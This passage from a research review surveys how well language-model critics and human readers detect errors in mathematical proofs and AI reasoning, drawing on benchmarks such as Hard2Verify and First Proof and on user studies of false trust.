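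The labels are also strict. For scoring, a proof counts as correct only if the experts found neither a fatal error nor a recoverable one, so a valid argument with a notation slip can be labelled flawed. Some of what looks like over-acceptance may therefore be reasonable leniency. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 11 cited the wrong earlier step for an otherwise correct statement, an error many referees would correct themselves. But logical leaps and missing cases make up a larger share, and a referee could not accept most of those.

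Specialised training helps on this kind of proof. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, which raised its balanced F1 from 61.5 to 79.1 on 94 held-out proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. However, the trained critic used a reference solution, which critics in the main test did not have.

### Newer models

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues ran four newer commercial models on Hard2Verify in October 2026 (*LeanPRM*, 2026). They report balanced accuracy for whole solutions, which is the ordinary average of the acceptance and catch rates. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1 and Claude Opus 5 81.0. In the original study a year earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78.2 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 89.7.

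The newer Claude models improve on the older one, but none of the four beats GPT-5. These scores don't show that critics have declined, because the prompts differ, the Claude models had a limited thinking budget, and the set has only 42 fully correct solutions, so a single verdict on one of them moves the average by more than a point. The scores do limit how often the models could have accepted flawed solutions. To average 86.0, Claude Fable 5.1 must have rejected at least 72% of the flawed solutions, even if it accepted every correct one.

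On ProcessBench, the older test of finding first errors, the same four models scored between 79.8 and 84.9, below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. This may be partly because the benchmark's labels now limit scores. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a critic with stricter standards loses points for flagging true but unsupported steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this happened to a critic they trained, though they have not tested it directly.

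### Is judging easier than solving?

If judging is much easier than solving, a model could reliably check work that it could not have produced. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right, and they conclude that judging tends to be easier.

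This comparison is a weak test of a critic's skill, because a critic that marks every step correct will be right exactly as often as the solver was. Across all of Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts match the experts' on about 75% of steps, while marking every step correct would match on 58%. The result shows that the models can find some of their own errors, but it is weak evidence about whether they could check proofs much harder than those they can write.

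A critic that has a reference solution no longer needs to solve the problem itself. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models grade 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on the usual scale from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model got above 0.53 with only the problem and the solution to be graded, and none reached 0.70 when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

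The average gain from this help was 0.06, smaller than those two ceilings suggest, and some smaller models did better without the reference because they failed to follow it. The solutions also contain planted errors and come from just six problems. Still, much of the difficulty evidently remains when the critic has a correct proof. It must still decide whether each departure from that proof is a mistake or a valid alternative.

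Pass-or-fail verdicts are easier for language models than more detailed ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a reference solution and asked, in effect, whether a proof should pass or fail. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of olympiad proofs with human grades, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. Failing every proof would have agreed with it 71.5% of the time. Grading all 200 proofs cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS-120B and more than $32 with Claude.

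Grayzel suggests that the reference saves the critic work, and points to a study without references in which cheap models trailed by about 10%. That is plausible, but it may not explain this tie, because GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.8 also tied on AdvancedMathBench, where neither had a reference.

### Do better solvers make better critics?

The results of the two expert-labelled tests seem to conflict on whether better solvers are better critics. Pandit and colleagues report that their ranking of critics roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a model needs a certain level of solving ability to judge. Kong and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation (0.21), on 31 doctoral-level problems, between how well a model wrote proofs and its balanced F1 as a critic.

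The two papers disagree less when the two error rates are considered separately. In Kong and colleagues' data, solving ability has a correlation of 0.78 with the catch rate and −0.49 with the acceptance rate. Better solvers catch more flaws, but some, especially GPT-5.5, also reject more good proofs. On Hard2Verify, almost every model accepted nearly all correct steps, so the ranking was in effect by catch rate, which is consistent with Kong and colleagues' results.

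The weak correlation is also fragile. It is based on only 91 proofs and eleven models, two of which are GPT-5.5 at different settings. With so few models, a correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6 could easily arise by chance. The correlation between the models' scores at writing undergraduate proofs and their balanced F1 on all 888 proofs is about 0.45. It rises to 0.82 without Claude Opus 4.8, a strong solver with very lenient standards, so this one model accounts for much of the apparent mismatch.

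Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether making a model better at solving problems also makes it a better critic, which correlations between models can't show. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its balanced accuracy as a critic on Hard2Verify did not improve, going from 37.1 to 33.6. A second copy, trained for the same number of updates on proofs with labelled steps, reached a balanced accuracy of 72.8.

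Some of that large gain probably comes from learning to give verdicts in the required format, since an unreadable answer counted as wrong and a critic that passed everything would have scored 50. But the first copy had to use the same format and did not improve. At least for small models, getting better at reaching answers does not by itself make a model better at judging proofs. It is not known whether this holds for the largest models, whose developers train them on many kinds of task at once.

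### Models checking their own work

Models may have trouble finding mistakes in their own work. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in its own solutions. Gemini may be biased towards its own work, or its mistakes may be harder to find, since GPT-5 had its lowest catch rate on Gemini's solutions too. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for all three critics to catch, including Claude itself.

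*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) can separate these explanations better because it has many more pairings. In the study, 21 open models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same developer's family, and those of models from other families. The tasks ranged from school mathematics to Sudoku, and all had checkable answers. A solution counted as correct if its answer was correct.

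They measure what a critic adds by supposing that a model keeps generating solutions until the critic accepts one:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the critic accepts 54 correct and 16 wrong, so 77% of the accepted solutions are correct, 17 points more than without the critic. If the critic accepted 90% of the wrong solutions too, only 60% of the accepted solutions would be correct, the same as without it.

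Checking across families gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest. Models that were better at solving were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues offer a partly reassuring explanation for the poor results of self-checking. Newer reasoning models often check themselves while solving, so a second check has less left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

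These models are small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters, and a test based on final answers doesn't show whether a critic noticed a faulty step in a solution that reached the right answer. The concern has still influenced how researchers design tests of proofs. For *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) chose problems with known answers partly because earlier work had found that model judges approach human accuracy but may do worse on their own solutions.

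### Longer thinking and repeated votes

A user with extra computing power can let a critic think for longer or ask it for several quick judgments. Pandit and colleagues compared the two approaches on Hard2Verify's step labels. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised gpt-oss-20B's balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 had a relative gain of about 12%. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

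They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential job, which several rushed readings can't replace. Voting can also fail for a statistical reason, because a majority vote strengthens the critic's existing tendency to accept or reject a step. If a quick reading accepts a particular wrong step 70% of the time, and the readings are independent, a majority of 15 readings will accept it 95% of the time. Voting helps on steps the critic usually judges correctly and hurts on the rest, so it will mostly make a lenient critic more consistently lenient.

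Other results broadly agree, though they suggest that both voting and longer thinking have limits. Ospanov and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 grades improved agreement with experts by about 5% in relative terms when the critic had a reference solution. They had set the models to vary little between attempts, so there were few differences among the grades for a vote to use. Longer thinking may also stop helping beyond some point. On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 had the same balanced F1, 76.0, at its two highest thinking settings.

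Repeated judgments are more useful when a single objection is enough to reject a proof. Kong and colleagues' trained critic caught 77.0% of flawed proofs in one pass and 85.0% when a proof had to be accepted in all eight passes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), eight further judgments from a second version of a model cut false acceptances from 4.5% to 1.1%.

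## Automated checks of research proofs compared with referees' reports

Olympiad and textbook problems usually have known solutions, which help experts label a model's proof. New research has no answer key, so researchers test critics' objections by comparing them with a referee's report or with a correction that the proof's author published later. Neither reference is complete. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long.

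### How First Proof referees its proofs

Many of the proofs in these tests come from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' unpublished work. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions in their paper *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could post solutions, and nobody graded them formally. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned some solutions that had looked credible at first. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

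*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of tests, run more like a journal's review process than the first. Four AI systems were given ten problems and produced 39 solutions. Thirty mathematicians from the relevant fields refereed them, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Each solution had two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it. Referees could ask each other to clarify a point of mathematics but had to reach their own judgement. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and an editorial board combined the referees' recommendations into one decision for each solution.

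Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician from the field to fix the error without reviewing the fix themselves. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The minor category therefore includes both correct proofs and slightly wrong ones. On the first problem, for example, all three referees asked for minor revisions to one solution because it failed to cite earlier work, so their rating is not evidence of a mathematical error.

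Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In the weaker solutions, Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems repeatedly wrote out routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that does not contain the result. One solution on weighted sums of random variables relied on a comparison lemma that the referees did not find in the cited sources. They also constructed a counterexample to the lemma.

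In its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a missing citation no longer affects the correctness score (*Third Batch*, 2026). It also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). The strongest system passed nine of the ten problems on correctness, and the weakest passed none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

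### Checking a proof module by module

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues use the second batch to test a new kind of critic. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, also helps to run First Proof. Their method is modelled on formal proofs, which a proof assistant can check mechanically. Formal proofs are easy to check partly because every lemma states its exact assumptions and conclusion. The new method keeps that structure but leaves the mathematics in ordinary language.

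First, a language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument linking them. The rewrite also records which modules rely on which, and circular dependencies are not allowed. The model can then compare the rewrite with the original and fix any discrepancies.

Next, the model checks each module separately. It receives the module's premises and argument, and the premises and conclusions of any other modules the argument uses. It assumes those other modules are correct and checks whether the argument establishes the module's conclusion. It also checks that the argument meets the other modules' premises before using their results.

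Finally, a separate model call turns all the objections into a verdict, at the strictness the user has chosen. An author about to publish may want to hear about typos that don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The whole procedure can run several times, with the proof accepted only if every run accepts it.

Automated checks can find errors like the one in a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first proves that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. Lemma 5.1 then uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. For example, the set {1, −2} doesn't contain the negative of either member, but its members have different signs.

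The lemma misstates an earlier result. To notice this, a critic that reads the solution from start to finish must recall exactly what that result said when it reaches the lemma. The rewritten version includes the exact statement in the material for checking the lemma. The critic found the mismatch and gave the lemma a score of 0.

The reliability of the check depends heavily on how the model rewrites the proof. If the model had copied the earlier result in its stronger form, Lemma 5.1 would have looked fine. The critic could still have caught the error in the earlier module, because the argument there would no longer have supported its conclusion. It is worse if the rewrite fills a gap without marking the change, because the critic then approves the repaired proof instead of the original.

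Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if the modules are short and each relies on only a few others, the amount of text a model must read for any one check does not grow with the length of the proof. Limiting the text should improve accuracy only to the extent that models judge short texts better than long ones, which other studies suggest they do.

On Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions with labelled steps, the modular critic and a plain critic that read the original solution both found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the modular critic wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Some of the benefit came from the rewriting, since a critic that read the whole rewritten proof in one go also did better than the plain critic.

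### Errors that authors disclosed

For a test on full research papers, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics preprints from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later disclosed an error in a particular place. The papers contain 109 such errors of varying importance. In one paper, a reader pointed out a miscalculation in a lemma, but the main results still held. In another, the authors had forgotten one of two equations that define a set, and they no longer knew whether their main result was true. The revision note for a third paper mentions only minor corrections to a theorem and a lemma.

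Each error's label gives its location, such as "Lemma 5", so a critic that objects to Lemma 5 for the wrong reason still gets credit. The study reports recall (the catch rate) and precision (the share of a critic's objections that match a known error).

Even after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both critics missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. The modular critic found more of the errors than the plain one and raised fewer unmatched objections. It kept its advantage on a subset of 35 papers with both a weaker and a stronger version of GPT-5.4.

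The unmatched objections may include real errors that the authors never disclosed. If a paper has three real errors and its author has disclosed one, a critic that finds all three and raises no other objection will score a precision of 33%, even though every objection was correct. The measured precision is therefore a lower bound, and experts would have to read the unmatched objections to determine the true figure.

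The recall estimate has a different weakness, which is that the set contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Errors that nobody has noticed may be harder for critics to catch too, in which case the real catch rate on research papers is below 60%.

### Errors that referees found

Referees can explain what is wrong in a proof as well as where. Barkallah and colleagues built a second set from First Proof's 39 solutions. They dropped one system, whose proofs contained a great many errors, on the organisers' advice. They kept only those remaining solutions that every referee had marked for major revisions or that every referee had found essentially flawless. This left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, with 24 distinct errors in total. Each error's label contains a quoted passage and an explanation of the mistake. In one label, the quoted sentence claims that a certain symmetry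 reverses a relation between geometric objects, and the explanation is that the proof gives no calculation or argument for this.

These proofs are harder, so the researchers switched to GPT-5.5. They told both critics to check definitions, confirm that every cited result applies, and look for counterexamples. The critics could search the web but could not open GitHub or First Proof's site, where they might have found the referees' reports.

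In a single run, the modular critic found 66% of the errors (about 16) with a precision of 77%, and the plain critic found 54% (about 13) with a precision of 76%. Each raised four or five false alarms across all sixteen proofs. The difference of three errors could easily be due to chance. Further runs raised the modular critic's recall to 71% but barely changed the plain critic's, so the plain critic was mostly missing the same errors every time.

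With only three correct proofs, the set provides very little evidence about acceptance rates. A critic could pass all three and still reject more than half of the correct proofs in other sets. The set also excludes minor revisions and split verdicts, the cases in which a second opinion would be most useful. First Proof's third batch could help with the shortage of correct proofs, since its five systems produced 23 passing solutions in total.

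Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' lists as complete, and think an objection that matches nothing in them is more likely to be a false alarm here than in the set of preprints. This seems a little optimistic, because a referee who has found one serious flaw has less reason to look for every other one. A few of the apparent false alarms may therefore point to real errors in the proofs.

GPT-5.5 also did nearly all the scoring. It merged the referees' reports into the list of 24 errors, wrote the critics' objections, and decided which objections matched which errors. If it matched too generously, both critics' scores are too high. The comparison between the critics is more reliable than either score, but it could still be wrong if one critic's objections are worded in a way that makes them easier to match. Three of First Proof's four systems were also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, so GPT-5.5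 was mostly judging proofs from its own model family. Lu and colleagues found on simpler tasks that models add less when they check work from related models.

*SnapJudge* (2026) reports another small test, based on reviewers' reports from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It used 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that they had described as correct, all from withdrawn submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the severity of the worst flaw in each proof from 0 to 10. The prompt tied the score to the repair that the proof needed, much as First Proof's editors did. A score of 3 or 4, for example, meant a real gap that a careful reader could close in one line. A flawed proof scored higher than a correct one 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This tests ranking, so an editor who wanted a verdict would still have to choose a cut-off, and any cut-off would let some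 flawed proofs through or stop some correct ones.

### Making the critic write out every step

A plain critic usually passes a step unless it finds something wrong. The agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) instead tries to expand each step into a more detailed argument, and passes the step only if the expansion succeeds.

For each step, the agent keeps separate lists of what it takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside literature, and which trivial rules it applies. Any outside result needs an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a note on why it applies. A step starts as open. It becomes verified when the expansion is complete, or flawed when the agent can name a specific false statement or invalid inference. The agent then examines the supposed flaw again, in case it is only a matter of convention. A proof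 passes only if every step ends up verified, and the agent gives up and rejects it after five attempts in a row without progress.

Sun tested the agent on 21 answers to First Proof's first batch. Eleven are valid, nine from Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia and two from OpenAI. Most of the ten invalid ones are proofs whose errors the project's organisers had described. The table gives averages over three trials and the balanced F1 calculated from those averages. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also runs Sun's method.

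| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 76.2 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 72.7 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 85.7 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 84.2 |

The agent caught every invalid proof, but it was no more accurate overall than the much simpler method of reading one sentence at a time. Both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, as the agent caught one more invalid proof but also rejected one more valid one. That trade-off might suit someone who minds accepting a false theorem more than losing time on a valid proof. *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, which also uses human verdicts on research-level problems as its reference, found a similar trade-off when it made its grading stricter.

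According to Sun, the flawed proofs that the plain critics missed contained false mathematical claims, from areas that the model did not know well, within a tidy and rigorous-looking argument. All three of the simpler methods repeatedly accepted one such proof, Aletheia's first answer to Question 7. If a proof presents a false claim as an established result, every later inference may be sound, and a critic that checks only the inferences will then miss the error.

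Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this "premise smuggling". They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the first-batch questions, and all eight failed. They could not confirm that any citation was invented, but every proof relied on an important unsupported claim. In one, the model stated that two probability measures were equivalent and called this a "fundamental result". The claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the question.

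The audit looks for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and asks a small model whether the claim needs support. It correctly identified five unsupported claims, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four used no such phrases. Most of them applied a genuine result where its conditions did not hold, an error a critic can notice only by comparing those conditions with the case at hand. The test set contained no valid proofs, so despite the audit's perfect precision, its rate of false alarms on valid proofs is unknown.

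The agent wrongly rejected three proofs over assumptions that specialists leave unstated. In a valid proof for Question 7, experts assumed, as is customary in the field, that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The general definition does not guarantee this, so the agent rejected the proof. Two proofs for Question 10 divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Experts take these entries to be positive, but the stated conditions allow them to be zero. Whether these rejections are mistakes is debatable, because a referee from the field would accept the steps, while a student might reasonably ask for another sentence.

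Twenty-one proofs is a small sample. Catching ten flawed proofs out of ten is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The questions had also been public for months. Sun discarded any run whose logs showed contact with First Proof material, but the logs don't show what a model saw in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when he simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. He suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussion of the answers, in which case the other models may have had some of the same help. Otherwise, a one-line request did better than his agent without that help.

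### A verifier that has the published proof

Published research papers offer a cheaper reference, since each contains a proof that a critic can compare with a new one. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) turns papers from three leading conferences in theoretical computer science into 300 tasks. In each task, a model receives the necessary definitions and earlier results and must prove a statement from the paper. Gemini 3.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, compares the new proof with the published one in four calls, and the proof passes if at least three of them accept it.

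Paparas and colleagues report that this verifier agreed with experts more than 90% of the time on 100 model-written proofs for separate tasks, of which experts had judged 50 correct and 50 incorrect. They describe these proofs as held out, but they also say they used the same task to tune the verifier's prompt, with an automatic tool called GEPA, until agreement passed 90%. Unless they kept some of the proofs out of the tuning, the figure partly measures how well the prompt fits those examples, and agreement on new proofs is probably lower.

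An overall figure also doesn't show the two error rates separately. At exactly 90%, the verifier makes ten mistakes in the 100 proofs. Its catch rate is 80% if all ten are flawed proofs that it accepts, and 100% if all ten are correct proofs that it rejects.

The difference matters most for weaker models. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of flawed ones, about 8 of the 204 proofs it passed from GPT-5.6 Pro would be wrong, compared with about 22 of the 91 it passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's share is higher because many more of its 300 proofs were flawed.

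The tasks also make it unlikely that the verifier will face the kind of error that Sun's plain critics missed, a false claim from an unfamiliar paper. Every proof must rest on the supplied material or on standard knowledge, and the instructions forbid citing anything else. A referee with a new manuscript has neither this protection nor a published proof for comparison, so 90% agreement here does not imply similar agreement on new research.

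Paparas and colleagues also used a critic that could not see the published proof to choose between two answers to the same problem. They ran a proof-writing system once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then had the second model criticise the first one's proof eight times. If at most half of the critiques accepted it, they submitted the second model's proof instead. The two runs solved 162 and 165 of the 300 problems, and the combination solved 213, close to the 217 that a perfect choice would have reached. They found that a model judges another model's proofs much better than its own. But the verifier that counted these successes is also a Gemini model, so a proof with a flaw that Gemini models tend to overlook would pass both the critic and the verifier.

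## Experiments with people who read AI reasoning

Most people who read a model's reasoning are not referees or trained annotators. Researchers test how well such readers check it by giving students or paid online workers traces whose errors are already known and counting how many errors they notice. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, performance ranged from finding nearly every error to doing little better than guessing.

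### Planted errors in short solutions

Readers did best in the experiment reported in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Its 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, read reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that require combining several facts. Some traces contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Readers had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell.

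| Format | Errors located (%) | False alarms on correct traces (%) | Readers' overall favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Series of smaller subproblems | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| One of several sampled solutions, with an agreement score | 73.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 60.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
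| General template, then its application | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |

Plain text gave the best results on both measures, but the traces averaged only 3.79 steps. A reader who knew that a trace contained an error and picked a step at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify averaged 9.3 steps, and each step was far harder to check. The 95.5% figure shows that people can check a few lines of simple reasoning when asked, a much easier task than checking a research proof or a reasoning model's full trace.

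Each reader also saw the same problem in all six formats, with an error in some versions but not others. This let them compare a suspicious line with its correct counterpart, which they normally couldn't do.

The comparison between formats is less certain than it looks in the table. Each reader judged each format only once in this task, so the two rates for each format are based on at most 50 judgements in total. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% fits two mistakes in 26 correct traces, and 20.8% fits five in 24. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors between plain text and the plan format is much too large to be due to chance. The flawed traces in the subproblem and template formats also included factual questions, unlike those in the other formats, so the location rates for these two formats partly reflect different material.

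Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found lower accuracy with plain text on slightly longer solutions. Each of the 125 participants reviewed ten solutions to grade-school problems, in one of four formats. The solutions had four to seven steps, and the planted errors were of nine kinds, including missing steps, wrong formulas and mistaken unit conversions. One problem asks for the floor area of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. If a solution converted the width of 60 inches to 6 feet, a reader who knows the conversion could catch the error from that line alone, but a missing step has no line to check.

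Readers of plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. If a solution was flawed, they also had to find the faulty step. Accuracy was 80.6% when the interface showed one highlighted step at a time, 82.5% when it presented the reasoning as lines of pseudocode, and 85.6% when it showed the steps as a diagram. Readers of the diagram were also the fastest, averaging 57.9 seconds per question compared with 64.7 for plain text.

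The two teams changed different things, which may explain why Zhou and colleagues found these gains while structured formats did poorly in Lim and colleagues' experiment. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how the screen displayed it. Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to reason in different ways, so their formats differed in wording, length and detail as well as layout. Presenting the same steps more clearly probably helps, while adding a plan or a template gives the reader more to check. The diagram may account for only part of the 12-point gain, because the interactive formats also included a summary of the problem's key numbers, with each variable in its own colour.

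Zhou and colleagues' results are less informative about false alarms. Their pool had 450 flawed solutions and only 50 correct ones, so a high score mostly reflects success at finding errors.

### Preferred formats and real mistakes

Readers may prefer a format that doesn't help them check reasoning better. In Lim and colleagues' survey, the plan format was the overall favourite, with 13 votes to plain text's 11, although readers had located far fewer errors with it. They most often named the subproblem format as the best for pinpointing errors and for critical evaluation, yet it had the highest false-alarm rate.

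Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch with mistakes that a model had made on its own. He had the open model Llama 3.3 70B write solutions as self-contained steps, each stating its goal, premises and intermediate result. Readers could click a step to see what it relied on, or write a correction for the model to use in a new attempt. The analysis included 80 participants, 37 who used this version and 43 who read ordinary step-by-step solutions. Each participant judged four answers to grade-school problems, two right and two wrong.

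People rated the structured version easier to use than ordinary text (6.09 out of 7, compared with 5.69) and more useful (5.83, compared with 5.43). But those who read the structured version judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary text. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 50% of the time. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the structure made people less accurate. The results still suggest that usefulness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. The structured solutions were also about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out any benefit of the clearer organisation.

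Schröppel also calculated how often readers' feedback led the model to a correct answer, but had to leave out anyone who never recognised a wrong answer. That left only 13 of the 37 people with the structured version and 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. More worryingly, this means that more than half of all participants missed both of the wrong answers they saw, even though the problems were school-level and participants were offered a bonus for good performance.

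### Missing steps and confident wording

Readers notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured this with 800 online workers, each of whom read one explanation of a model's moral judgement. The model had judged whether behaviour was acceptable from an image and a short description of the situation. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others to remove an important premise or inference, introduce a contradiction, or add an invented detail. They asked each reader whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

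| Explanation | Readers who reported an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or inference | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |

Readers accepted 84.5% of the intact explanations, so their balanced F1 was about 76 for contradictions and 54 for omissions, the latter little better than guessing. As with the skipped age rule in the stroke-risk trace, a reader can spot an omission only by working out what should be there. Park and colleagues also tested models that can process images and found the same weakness. When they examined unedited reasoning from six such models, omissions were the most common fault.

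Wording mattered too. Some explanations used confident phrases such as "without doubt", while others used neutral words such as "likely". Confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. If half of readers reported an error with neutral wording, about 38% would do so with confident wording. This estimate combines intact and flawed explanations, so some of the effect may be fewer false alarms. Confident wording had almost no effect on how much readers said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the change.

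Park and colleagues also report that people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it (a correlation of −0.29). They interpret this as evidence that agreement makes people scrutinize the reasoning less carefully. The same correlation would also arise if people noticed an error and then sensibly became less willing to accept the verdict. The experiment didn't manipulate agreement separately, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

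### Answers that readers can't work out for themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that most of their participants could not solve, because someone who can solve a problem may not need the model's reasoning. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

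Each of five groups had 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had given its answer.

The main measure was false trust, which is the share of the answers a reader judged correct that were actually wrong:

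false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

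In Palod and colleagues' results, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet they write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust over this baseline. In a footnote, they mention the baseline group's high false trust and attribute it to the readers' limited knowledge of the subjects, but readers in all five groups had limited knowledge by design.

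The full trace made people accept many more right answers but hardly changed how many wrong ones they accepted. That improved their judgement, although it would not protect anyone from a wrong answer. The one-sided argument made people accept more answers of both kinds, so part of its effect was to persuade them whether or not the answer was right. Only the arguments for and against substantially improved both rates, but the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, even before accounting for each person having made several judgements.

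False trust depends on how often the model is wrong, as does the share of flawed proofs among those a critic accepts. If the model got 10% of answers wrong instead of 50%, false trust among readers of the full trace would fall to about 7%, although they would still accept 54% of the wrong answers they saw.

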